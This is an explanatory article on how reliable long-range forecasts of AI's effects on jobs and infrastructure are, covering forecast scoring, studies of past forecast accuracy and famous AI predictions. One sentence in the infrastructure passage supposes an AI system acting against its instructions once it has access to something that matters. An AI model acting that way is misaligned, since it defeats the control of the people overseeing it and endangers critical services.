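# How reliable are long-range forecasts that AI will displace human work and disrupt infrastructure?

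## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and society are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and how this will affect jobs and essential services. AI researchers, economists, government officials and company leaders make these forecasts. A forecast's range is the number of years between the day someone makes it and the date it concerns, and a range of ten years or more counts as long.

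Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary widely. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. In a projection from the Wharton Budget Model, AI raises economic output by just 1.5% by 2035. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) cite both in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and argue that such debates often conflate separate questions: how far AI will advance, how that will affect the economy, and what governments should do about it.

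### Capability, adoption and effect

A hypothetical forecast that AI will eliminate a third of office jobs by 2045 depends on three developments. Machines have to do office work better than people and at a lower price. Firms have to buy the machines and reorganize around them. And the work lost has to outweigh any new work that appears. A forecaster can correctly predict the machines' performance and price but still be wrong about adoption and net job losses.

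*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, separates capability, deployment and effect in much the same way. A capability exists once one system has it, even if only inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when widely used products contain it. The effect begins when productivity, labor markets or national security measurably shift. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labor until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

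Forecasts of damage to critical infrastructure (the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, communications, payments and hospitals) depend on a separate set of conditions, which vary with how the damage happens. People may use AI to attack a power grid, which requires a capable system and a weak target, but the power company need not have adopted AI. An operator may rely on an AI system that makes an error, which requires adoption but not great capability. An AI system may also act against its instructions, which requires some ability to act alone and access to something that matters. Slow adoption would reduce the risk from errors much more than the risk from attacks.

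Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.6 chance that AI outperforms people at most office work by 2045, a 0.5 chance that most firms adopt it by then if it does, and a 0.4 chance that a third of office jobs disappear if they adopt it. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. A second forecaster who agrees on the 0.6 but gives 0.9 to each later step arrives at 0.49. A third who also agrees on the 0.6 but gives 0.2 and 0.1 to the later steps arrives at 0.012, about one-fortieth of the second forecaster's figure. If the first forecaster became certain that AI would outperform people at most office work by 2045, the overall chance would rise only from 0.12 to 0.20.

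Real forecasters split in a similar way. Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in economists' forecasts of US labor force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) in 2050. Disagreement about how far AI will have advanced accounted for 0.2% of the variance, and disagreement about the effects of a given advance accounted for 39.7%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

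Multiplying probabilities is easy to misuse. Each step's probability has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened; otherwise, the forecaster counts the same doubt twice. Splitting a claim into ten steps and giving each a generous-sounding 0.8 yields 0.11, which may depend more on how the claim was split than on how likely it is. The product also covers only one route to the outcome. Firms might cut staff because they expect AI to improve, even if it does not yet outperform anyone, and a full forecast would have to add that chance.

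### What the terms mean

Two much-cited definitions come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 AI researchers answered. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern capability alone, and the HLMI question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of FAOL only by 2116, although one would expect the dates to be close because an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Specialists also confuse capability with deployment. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the wording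 of the question does not.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined even more loosely. Broadly, it means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of work, but the forecast date depends on the exact definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers in its charter to "most economically valuable work". The forecasting company FutureSearch compares predictions of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. That standard leaves out jobs such as plumbing and nursing, so it will presumably be met sooner. A related term, transformative AI, was originally defined by its effect rather than its capabilities, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

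Displacement is the loss of jobs or paid work to machines. In *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's impact on labor, Lee (2026) warns that AI will affect more workers without necessarily displacing them, since some will produce more and some firms will create new work. If machines take over ten million jobs while eight million new ones appear, "ten million displaced" and "two million fewer jobs" are both true. The choice of statistic also matters, because unemployment figures count only people who are looking for work. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume very rapid AI progress, the median forecast for 2050 put unemployment at a mild 6% but had labor force participation falling from about 62% to 55%.

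### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters use several methods, and many combine them. In a judgment forecast, a person weighs the evidence and names a date or a probability. In a survey, researchers ask many people, usually experts, the same question and report the middle or the spread of their answers. A tournament adds rewards for accuracy. In one example, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that Hadshar describes, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a verified record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) went through four stages of forecasting and debate. Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, which Sarma and colleagues estimate has grown by a factor of four to six each year since 2010. A model links several quantities through explicit assumptions, such as how much computing power would match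 a human brain and when it will become affordable. A scenario describes one possible future in detail, often without a probability, so that planners can consider what they would do in it.

### Questions, scores and baselines

The statement that AI will transform work is too vague to score. A scorable question needs a date and a rule, both fixed in advance, that anyone could use to decide whether the answer was yes or no. Forecasters call this decision "resolution". For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers one wave of LEAP, a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Panelists gave the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Any AI-driven event of that size would count, so these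 forecasts are not specifically about infrastructure. They also can't be compared with the expert study that MIT Sloan reports, because that study defines a "catastrophic" outcome as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Writing a good rule for settling a forecast is hard. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the rule that the forecasting site Metaculus uses for AGI as too strict because it includes robotics, which lags, and too loose because a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs. Another LEAP question asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the best match to reality. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the answers may not be probabilities. A panelist who is sure that 30% of colleagues will pick "rapid progress" would answer 30% without meaning that rapid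 progress has a 30% chance of happening.

The Brier score is the usual measure of a forecast once the question has settled. Brier (1950) devised it at the US Weather Bureau, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, because earlier scoring systems encouraged forecasters to aim for a good score instead of reporting what they thought. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes the modern form, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

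Because errors are squared, forecasters minimize their expected score, where lower is better, by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Stating 0% instead raises the expected score to 0.10, and stating 30% raises it to 0.13. Small changes to the scoring rule can remove this incentive. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) contains a proof that one variant, which weights the score by how long a person took part, rewards overstated early probabilities on some questions that might settle ahead of schedule.

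We can learn little from a single score, because events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) gives the example of rain, which should fall on about 20% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 20% chance. In an early check of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that it rained about half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

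A forecast's score therefore has to be compared with that of a simple baseline. Brier gave ten real forecasts that score 0.095 on the modern scale (his original scale gives scores twice as large, from 0 to 2). It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting "30%" every time would have earned a worse score of 0.21. For technology and the economy, the simplest baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues", and how hard they are to beat depends on the question. "No change" is easy to beat for AI capability, because the length of task that leading systems can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to figures that Sarma and colleagues cite. It is much harder to beat for labor force participation, which the US Congressional Budget Office projects will be 62.1% in the late 2040s, almost exactly today's level.

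AI systems now make forecasts too, and these can be scored in the same way. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), language models predicted 3,068 measured effects of economic interventions from 39 papers. Their predictions were clearly more accurate than both a forecast of zero effect and the average effect in other papers, and their stated ranges contained the true result about as often as they should.

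### Past cases or present details

Brier's 30% is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Weather forecasters can calculate base rates from thousands of past days, but anyone forecasting AI first has to decide which past events are of the same kind, and there are few candidates.

Economists tend to start from earlier technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, reports that some economists expected a slow economic response because electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Sarma and colleagues put the lag between American factories' first adoption of electricity and sector-wide gains at two to four decades. The other approach is to start from the details of AI itself. Software spreads over existing networks, ChatGPT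 reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help deploy itself.

The ChatGPT figure measures how fast people tried a product, while the electricity figure measures how long factories took to get more output from a technology they already had. The two conflict less than they seem to, and both could hold for AI. A sensible forecaster starts from the base rate and moves away from it for stated reasons, but with so few past cases, the base rate depends heavily on which ones are counted. The details of the current case can also mislead, because people can always give a vivid account of why this time is different, and could do so even in past cases that turned out not to be.

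### Forecasts that come due too late

A forecast made in 2026 about the year 2050 can be scored in 2051 at the earliest, long after the decisions it was meant to inform. Even then it yields only one result, and measuring calibration takes dozens. AGI forecasts are even harder to evaluate because a single event would settle all of them at once, and Sarma and colleagues note that none has yet resolved. Lee points out a further problem for job forecasts, which is that statistical agencies repeatedly revise employment and wage figures, so the data may still change after a forecast comes due.

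A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a warning about attacks on the power grid leads operators to fix vulnerabilities and so prevents a blackout, the forecast is self-defeating and scores badly even though it was useful. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. The chip industry treated Moore's Law, an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips, as a target and worked to keep up with it.

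Judging the reliability of long-range forecasts therefore requires indirect evidence. One source is how older forecasts turned out, though studies of past accuracy have their own limits. Another is how well the same people forecast questions that resolve soon. In the LEAP wave that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports, panelists gave both dates for AGI and near-term forecasts of the length of task AI can complete. Sarma and colleagues doubt how much near-term scores show about long-range reliability, because skill on short-term, precisely worded questions may not transfer to vague and distant ones.

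A more unusual remedy is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching another group's forecasts when nobody can observe the outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) covers a test in which researchers randomly assigned people to this method, ordinary scoring or no scoring. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were slightly but not significantly less accurate than those under ordinary scoring, and clearly more accurate than those under no scoring. The method gets people to work harder at their answers, but it cannot reveal an error that both groups share, which is the main worry with an unprecedented event.

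Conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if something else happens first, allow an early, partial check. Karger and colleagues asked for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. When that year's data arrive, the forecasts for the scenario closest to what happened can be scored for the first time, but those for the other two scenarios can never be scored.

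## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Several studies have counted how many old long-range forecasts came true, with success rates ranging from 14% to 76%. Much of that range comes from which forecasts the researchers chose and what they counted as a success, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing both. None of these studies is about AI, but people forecasting AI's effects in 2050 rely on the same methods that earlier forecasters used for the year 2000: expert opinion, trend lines, models and scenarios.

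### What 435 old forecasts show

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked the largest collection of long-range forecasts. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned the work and picked 17 documents for their forecasts at least ten years ahead, though one turned out to contain none of its own. The other 16, which include UN population projections, NASA technology outlooks and the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, yielded 769 forecasts. Mullins's team looked for evidence of whether and when each predicted event had happened, and could settle 435. Mullins dropped 12 with extreme errors, all failures, from the statistical tests, which left 423.

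About 35% of the 435 forecasts succeeded. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend did best, at 48%, followed by those based on looser, qualitative trend analysis (41%), models (38%) and scenarios (30%). Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time. By subject, 41% of population forecasts and 37% of technology forecasts succeeded, but only 17 of the 91 economic forecasts did.

If these results carried over to AI, they would favor extrapolated trends over surveys of experts and cast doubt on forecasts of growth and employment. But the comparison of methods is weak. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single study that RAND published in 1964, covering vaccines, weather forecasting and intelligent machines. Half of the 80 numerical trend forecasts came from one UN report on urban and rural population. Cities grow more steadily than new inventions appear, so the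 difference in subject probably explains some of the gap between methods. When the UN's food agency applied trend analysis to farming, two of its ten forecasts succeeded. Mullins also could not tell whether economic forecasts did poorly because of their subject or their method, since more than half of them came from scenarios, one of the weaker methods.

Among forecasts of events that had happened, Mullins also found that errors were split about equally between early and late. This result leaves out nearly 190 of the 423 forecasts, whose events had not happened and so had no dates to compare. Many of those forecasts presumably named too early a date, so the result does not rule out a general tendency to predict events too soon. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the statistical sample had come true in any year. Those 19 events happened about six years sooner, on average, than predicted,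 which would make the experts look too cautious if the other forecasts were ignored.

One of the study's main claims, that every method beat random guessing, is based on a reasoning error. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and tested whether each method did significantly worse than that. None did, and Mullins took this to mean that they all did better. But expert opinion scored only 17%. Scenarios, models and both kinds of trend analysis did beat 21%, by margins too large to attribute to chance.

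### A wider target for distant forecasts

Mullins counted an event as on time if the forecast date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast range. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. For a forecast made in 1960 about 2000, the margin grows to twelve years, so the event could happen any time from 1988 to 2012. This makes distant forecasts easier to get right, so success rates at different ranges are not comparable, though a wider margin makes some sense because nobody expects a forty-year forecast to hit the exact year.

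Scored this way, accuracy did not fall with distance. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But longer-range forecasts had wider targets, which made them more likely to succeed by luck. In an appendix to the study, Mullins calculated the chance of a lucky hit by assuming that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a forecast range of *t* years, the target is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, so the chance of hitting it is (1 + 0.6*t*)/59, or 12% at ten years, 22% at twenty and 32% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts therefore beat luck by 22 percentage points. For the forecasts beyond 20 years, which ran to 36 years at most, luck alone would give a success rate somewhere between 23% and 38%, so they beat luck by at most 13 points and possibly not at all.

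These margins are rough because the 59-year span is arbitrary and using it assumes that every predicted event will eventually happen. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the span. Any rule that widens the target in proportion to the forecast's range will hide some of the decline in accuracy.

An earlier project by the same firm, which Fye and colleagues published in 2013, did find that accuracy declined over longer horizons. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarizes its results. Under the same 30% rule, technology forecasts succeeded 38–39% of the time up to ten years out and 14% of the time from eleven years on. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, the range where Mullins's largest group begins. For forecasts of 11 to 20 years, which both studies cover, Fye and colleagues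 found a 14% success rate and Mullins found 33%. Because both studies came from the same firm and used the same rule, the difference probably comes from the documents they used, and neither study can establish how fast accuracy declines.

The rule also treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, which suits inventions better than quantities. For example, two labor force forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000 were recorded as fulfilled in 1968 and 1969. They counted as misses of more than thirty years until Mullins removed them as outliers.

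### Computing against everything else

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, contains one of the best-known sets of technology forecasts. It lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the 20th century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes a 2002 assessment by Richard Albright, in which eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast passed if its average rating fell in the top two grades, and about 45% did.

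The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to homes, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with under 50% in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to the fact that computing and communications had been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters could follow the trend.

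Kahn and Wiener also roughly indicated their confidence, which few forecasters of the time did, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. That sentence is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser checked it against the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means a probability between about 17% and 83%, so they must have thought the 100 innovations on the first list were more than 83% likely. If they had given each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

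Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found the same split between information technology and the rest in later forecasts. They drew 81 statements from five works about warfare in 2020, written between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army technologists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap that large is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

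That 0.76 is the most favorable figure in this literature for a large set of long-range technology forecasts, but it rests on a lenient standard. A technology counted as available if anyone in any developed country had qualified a working system through tests, offered one for sale or put one into even experimental use. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because how widely armies adopt a weapon depends on wars and politics as well as engineering. Their result therefore measures the accuracy of capability forecasts, not forecasts of adoption or job loss.

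Other choices make the figure hard to interpret. Kott and Perconti turned hedged statements, such as that a technology might be available if research went well, into plain predictions. Forecasters therefore got full credit for a hit and full blame for a miss, even when they had called the outcome only possible. Statements too vague to grade were left out. The list also contains near-opposite predictions from different writers, such as that an electromagnetic gun will operate on an aircraft and that no such guns will be available on land or in the air. Both can't be right, but one very likely is. Kott and Perconti graded the predictions in 2018, so some of the misses still had two years to come true.

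Kott and Perconti consider it a more serious gap that they did not count technologies that arrived but that none of their sources had predicted. A forecaster who correctly predicts twenty inventions but misses the one that changes warfare gets a perfect score. For anyone preparing for AI, missed developments could matter more than false alarms.

They find their result broadly in line with two other studies of forecasts more than 20 years ahead: Albright's, and one in which forecasters in 1981 judged 18 possible developments in mental health care. The forecasters expected nine to happen by 2011 and nine not to, and they were right about 13, or 72%. That sounds close to 0.76, but every answer was yes or no, so tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

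### Probabilities up to 25 years out

Almost none of these forecasters stated probabilities, so nobody can properly calculate Brier scores for them. The exception is a set of political forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). The forecasters gave the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power. Those asked in 1997 also gave the chance that each of a set of borders would change or a region would break away.

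Tetlock and colleagues compared the results with two simple rules. The "no change" rule gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gives every event a probability equal to how often such events turned out to happen, which no one could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier scores.

| Question and range | Specialists | Non-specialists | No change | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
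| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

In 25-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists had half the error of the base-rate rule. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, specialists did no better than other well-informed people, and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear questions. So expertise can help over decades, but only on some subjects, and it would have been hard to say beforehand which ones.

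These results soften Tetlock's earlier view. In a 2015 book, he and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years out, apart from the obvious and some lucky hits. But the new evidence is thin. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear result depends on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they attributed any predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." Labor force participation has also changed slowly so far, unlike the abilities of AI systems.

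The same forecasters also estimated the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat, and their scores show why forecasts of rare disasters, including a major attack on a power grid, are hard to judge. For the ten years from 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance at 5% on average and the others at 13%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the specialists scored better. If they had been used in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over the 10- and 25-year questions against 0.73 for the rest. One outcome isn't enough to tell whether the specialists understood the risk better or were lucky.

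Forecasters can also underestimate how risk accumulates over long periods. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly risk becomes 63% over a century. When people in the study gave a five-year risk of 10% or more, their 10- and 25-year estimates were mostly lower than this formula implies. They may have stayed too close to their five-year estimate, although some could have had reasons to expect the risk to fall.

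### Kurzweil and other futurists

Public arguments about long-range forecasting usually focus on famous individuals, especially the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted accelerating progress in computing and AI. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. In the version of this claim that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis popularized, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. In *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy*, Luu (2022) checked the list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and put their accuracy at 7%.

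Leniency about dates can't explain that gap, because Kurzweil's figure would still be 78% without the 12 near misses. The two sides must disagree about what Kurzweil predicted or about what has happened since. One prediction that is easy to check dates from 2001, when Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the actual rate at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. Luu thinks Kurzweil habitually rounded such figures up and fitted curves to them without asking what was driving the growth. Chip engineers around 2000 already expected computer speeds to stop improving at the old rate, for physical reasons that a curve of past performance would not have shown.

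Other futurists did about as badly under Luu's grading. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of these writers extended trends, which seems to contradict Mullins's finding that trend analysis worked best, but the kinds of trends differed. UN demographers projected populations from decades of official counts, while the futurists assumed that exponential growth would continue or speed up in nearly everything.

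Luu took the futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid handpicking failures. None of them had a good record, so Luu added better forecasters from memory, which Luu acknowledges could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, which Luu credits to deep knowledge of the software industry. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. All these percentages should be read with caution, because a forecaster can get everything right by predicting that little will change.

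Karnofsky (2022), in the Cold Takes blog post *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reached a more favorable verdict on a different group, the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He reported that Asimov got about half of his predictions right, many of them far from obvious, at ranges of 30 years and often more than 50. Clarke was right about as often, though his correct predictions were less impressive, and Heinlein was right closer to 35% of the time. Karnofsky thought it "unfair" to judge today's AI forecasts by this record, because the writers had put much less work into theirs.

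The grading is open to dispute here too. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner." The scorers marked this wrong, and a reader objected, with some justification, because people were in orbit twelve years later. The prediction was wrong only if Heinlein meant travel for ordinary passengers. Luu and Karnofsky disagree less than their tone suggests, because they graded different people by different standards. Neither compared the futurists' forecasts with what an informed person of the time would have predicted.

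### Which findings survive the objections

Muehlhauser reviewed this body of work for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from it. One reason is vague wording. The 1964 RAND study forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. The same study expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Other forecasts were precise but nearly impossible to check, because nobody had kept the right statistics.

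Muehlhauser's other objections concern how people made the forecasts. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a 50% success rate could reflect good judgment or overconfidence. Hardly anyone planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to strive for accuracy. Almost no forecasts had a baseline to show how hard the questions were, and Muehlhauser does not find the random-guess comparisons in Mullins and in Fye and colleagues convincing. No one randomly assigned forecasters to methods, so it is risky to attribute better results to the method. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the Mullins study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

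These objections weaken the favorable findings as much as the unfavorable ones. Kott and Perconti's 0.76 has no baseline. For example, one of their sources predicted in 1999 that a drone would carry a laser designator. An informed officer might have thought that close to certain, but no one collected such estimates for comparison. The graders were Army employees judging forecasts about their own field, and they had to guess what the original writers meant. A generous guess would raise the score. Some of the forecasts may also have helped bring about the research they predicted, since people who plan military research read this kind of work. By the same reasoning, the 14% in Fye and colleagues and Luu's 7% do not prove that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Bold forecasts that are right one time in seven could be useful if everyone else thought the events impossible.

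Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than overall accuracy rates, because the same graders applied the same rules to both groups. Forecasts about computing and information were more accurate than those about other technologies in two collections made about thirty years apart, with different forecasters and graders. This is modest evidence for forecasting AI capability from measured trends, although AI has a history of failed predictions. The finding that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident also holds if Muehlhauser read them correctly, because it depends only on their stated confidence and the outcomes. Tetlock and colleagues avoid most of the objections by using precise questions, probabilities and baselines, but they had few forecasters and chose questions that were likely to be predictable.

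The evidence is weakest on forecasts of technology's effects. *Futurism's Track Record* gives one reader's impression, from many old predictions and histories of invention, that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would become technically feasible, too optimistic about when, and as poor as everyone else at foreseeing the long-term social consequences. No scoring supports this, but it is consistent with the low success rate of economic forecasts in Mullins. It is also consistent with the work of Kott and Perconti, who could report a high score only after setting aside the question of who would use the technology.

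## Past warnings about thinking machines, mass unemployment and computer failure

People who doubt today's AI forecasts usually cite famous failures, above all those of the 1960s AI pioneers who expected machines to match people within a generation. They rarely cite success rates. Several of these forecasts were more careful than the versions people now repeat, so the original wording and dates matter.

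### Machine intelligence

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Many writers date the sentence to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, and The American Interest (2020) dates it to 1956. Muehlhauser (2016) traced early AI forecasts to their sources and dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, and machines still cannot do every kind of work.

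Simon did not expect people to run out of jobs, though. In the same passage he argued that they would keep the work in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as handling rough terrain, solving unusual problems and serving customers face to face. He was applying the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even if a machine is better at everything, its owner gains most by using it where its lead is largest. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the 1960 paper's predictions about work held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI. Simon was therefore better at predicting the consequences of the technology than its feasibility, while futurists are usually better at predicting feasibility.

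In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. His error can be traced to the assumptions and methods of early AI research. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, some early researchers thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Their programs also worked mainly on carefully simplified problems, and the methods failed on larger ones. A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after the talk, but it could do little besides play chess.

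In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". This was the most extreme forecast of the period, but Minsky denied making it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot could plan its own way around the moon when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Minsky did write in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved", which was wrong if a generation means 25 or 30 years.

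In three forecasts between 1959 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good put advanced thinking machines 16 to 24 years away, though he was not always describing the same machine. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he chose 1978 as the date for machines that could take over the hardest scientific problems. In 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

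Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found the same habit in a much larger collection of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, most commonly 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The paper also tested the joke that forecasters always expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

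Armstrong and Sotala were also mistaken in finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. They had apparently read it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them. The share of predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among people working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but the clustering seems to come mostly from people with a special interest in AGI.

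A forecaster can keep moving back the predicted arrival of AI without reasoning badly. If AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is 20 years, and it stays 20 years for as long as AI has not arrived. A forecaster who believed this in both 1960 and 2010 would have been consistent. But a 3.4% yearly chance also implies an 87% chance of arrival within sixty years. A long run of years without AI should therefore have lowered the estimated yearly chance, unless new evidence of progress raised it again.

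### Radiologists and Go players

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, made the best-known recent forecast about a single occupation. He said at a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though "it might be 10 years". The five-year and ten-year deadlines have both passed.

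An economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade. Radiologists are in short supply, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Gans, who was in the audience when Hinton spoke in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton knew a great deal about whether AI could read scans, but whether to stop training radiologists also depended on what else they do and how hospitals work.

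The prediction about scans was partly right. One model from 2017 detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, describes systems that can now draft preliminary interpretations. But Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, explains that most models detect a single finding in one type of image, and that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Earlier software had raised similar hopes. By 2010 radiologists were using software to help read about 74% of American mammograms, but a study of 43 clinics found that the clinics that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

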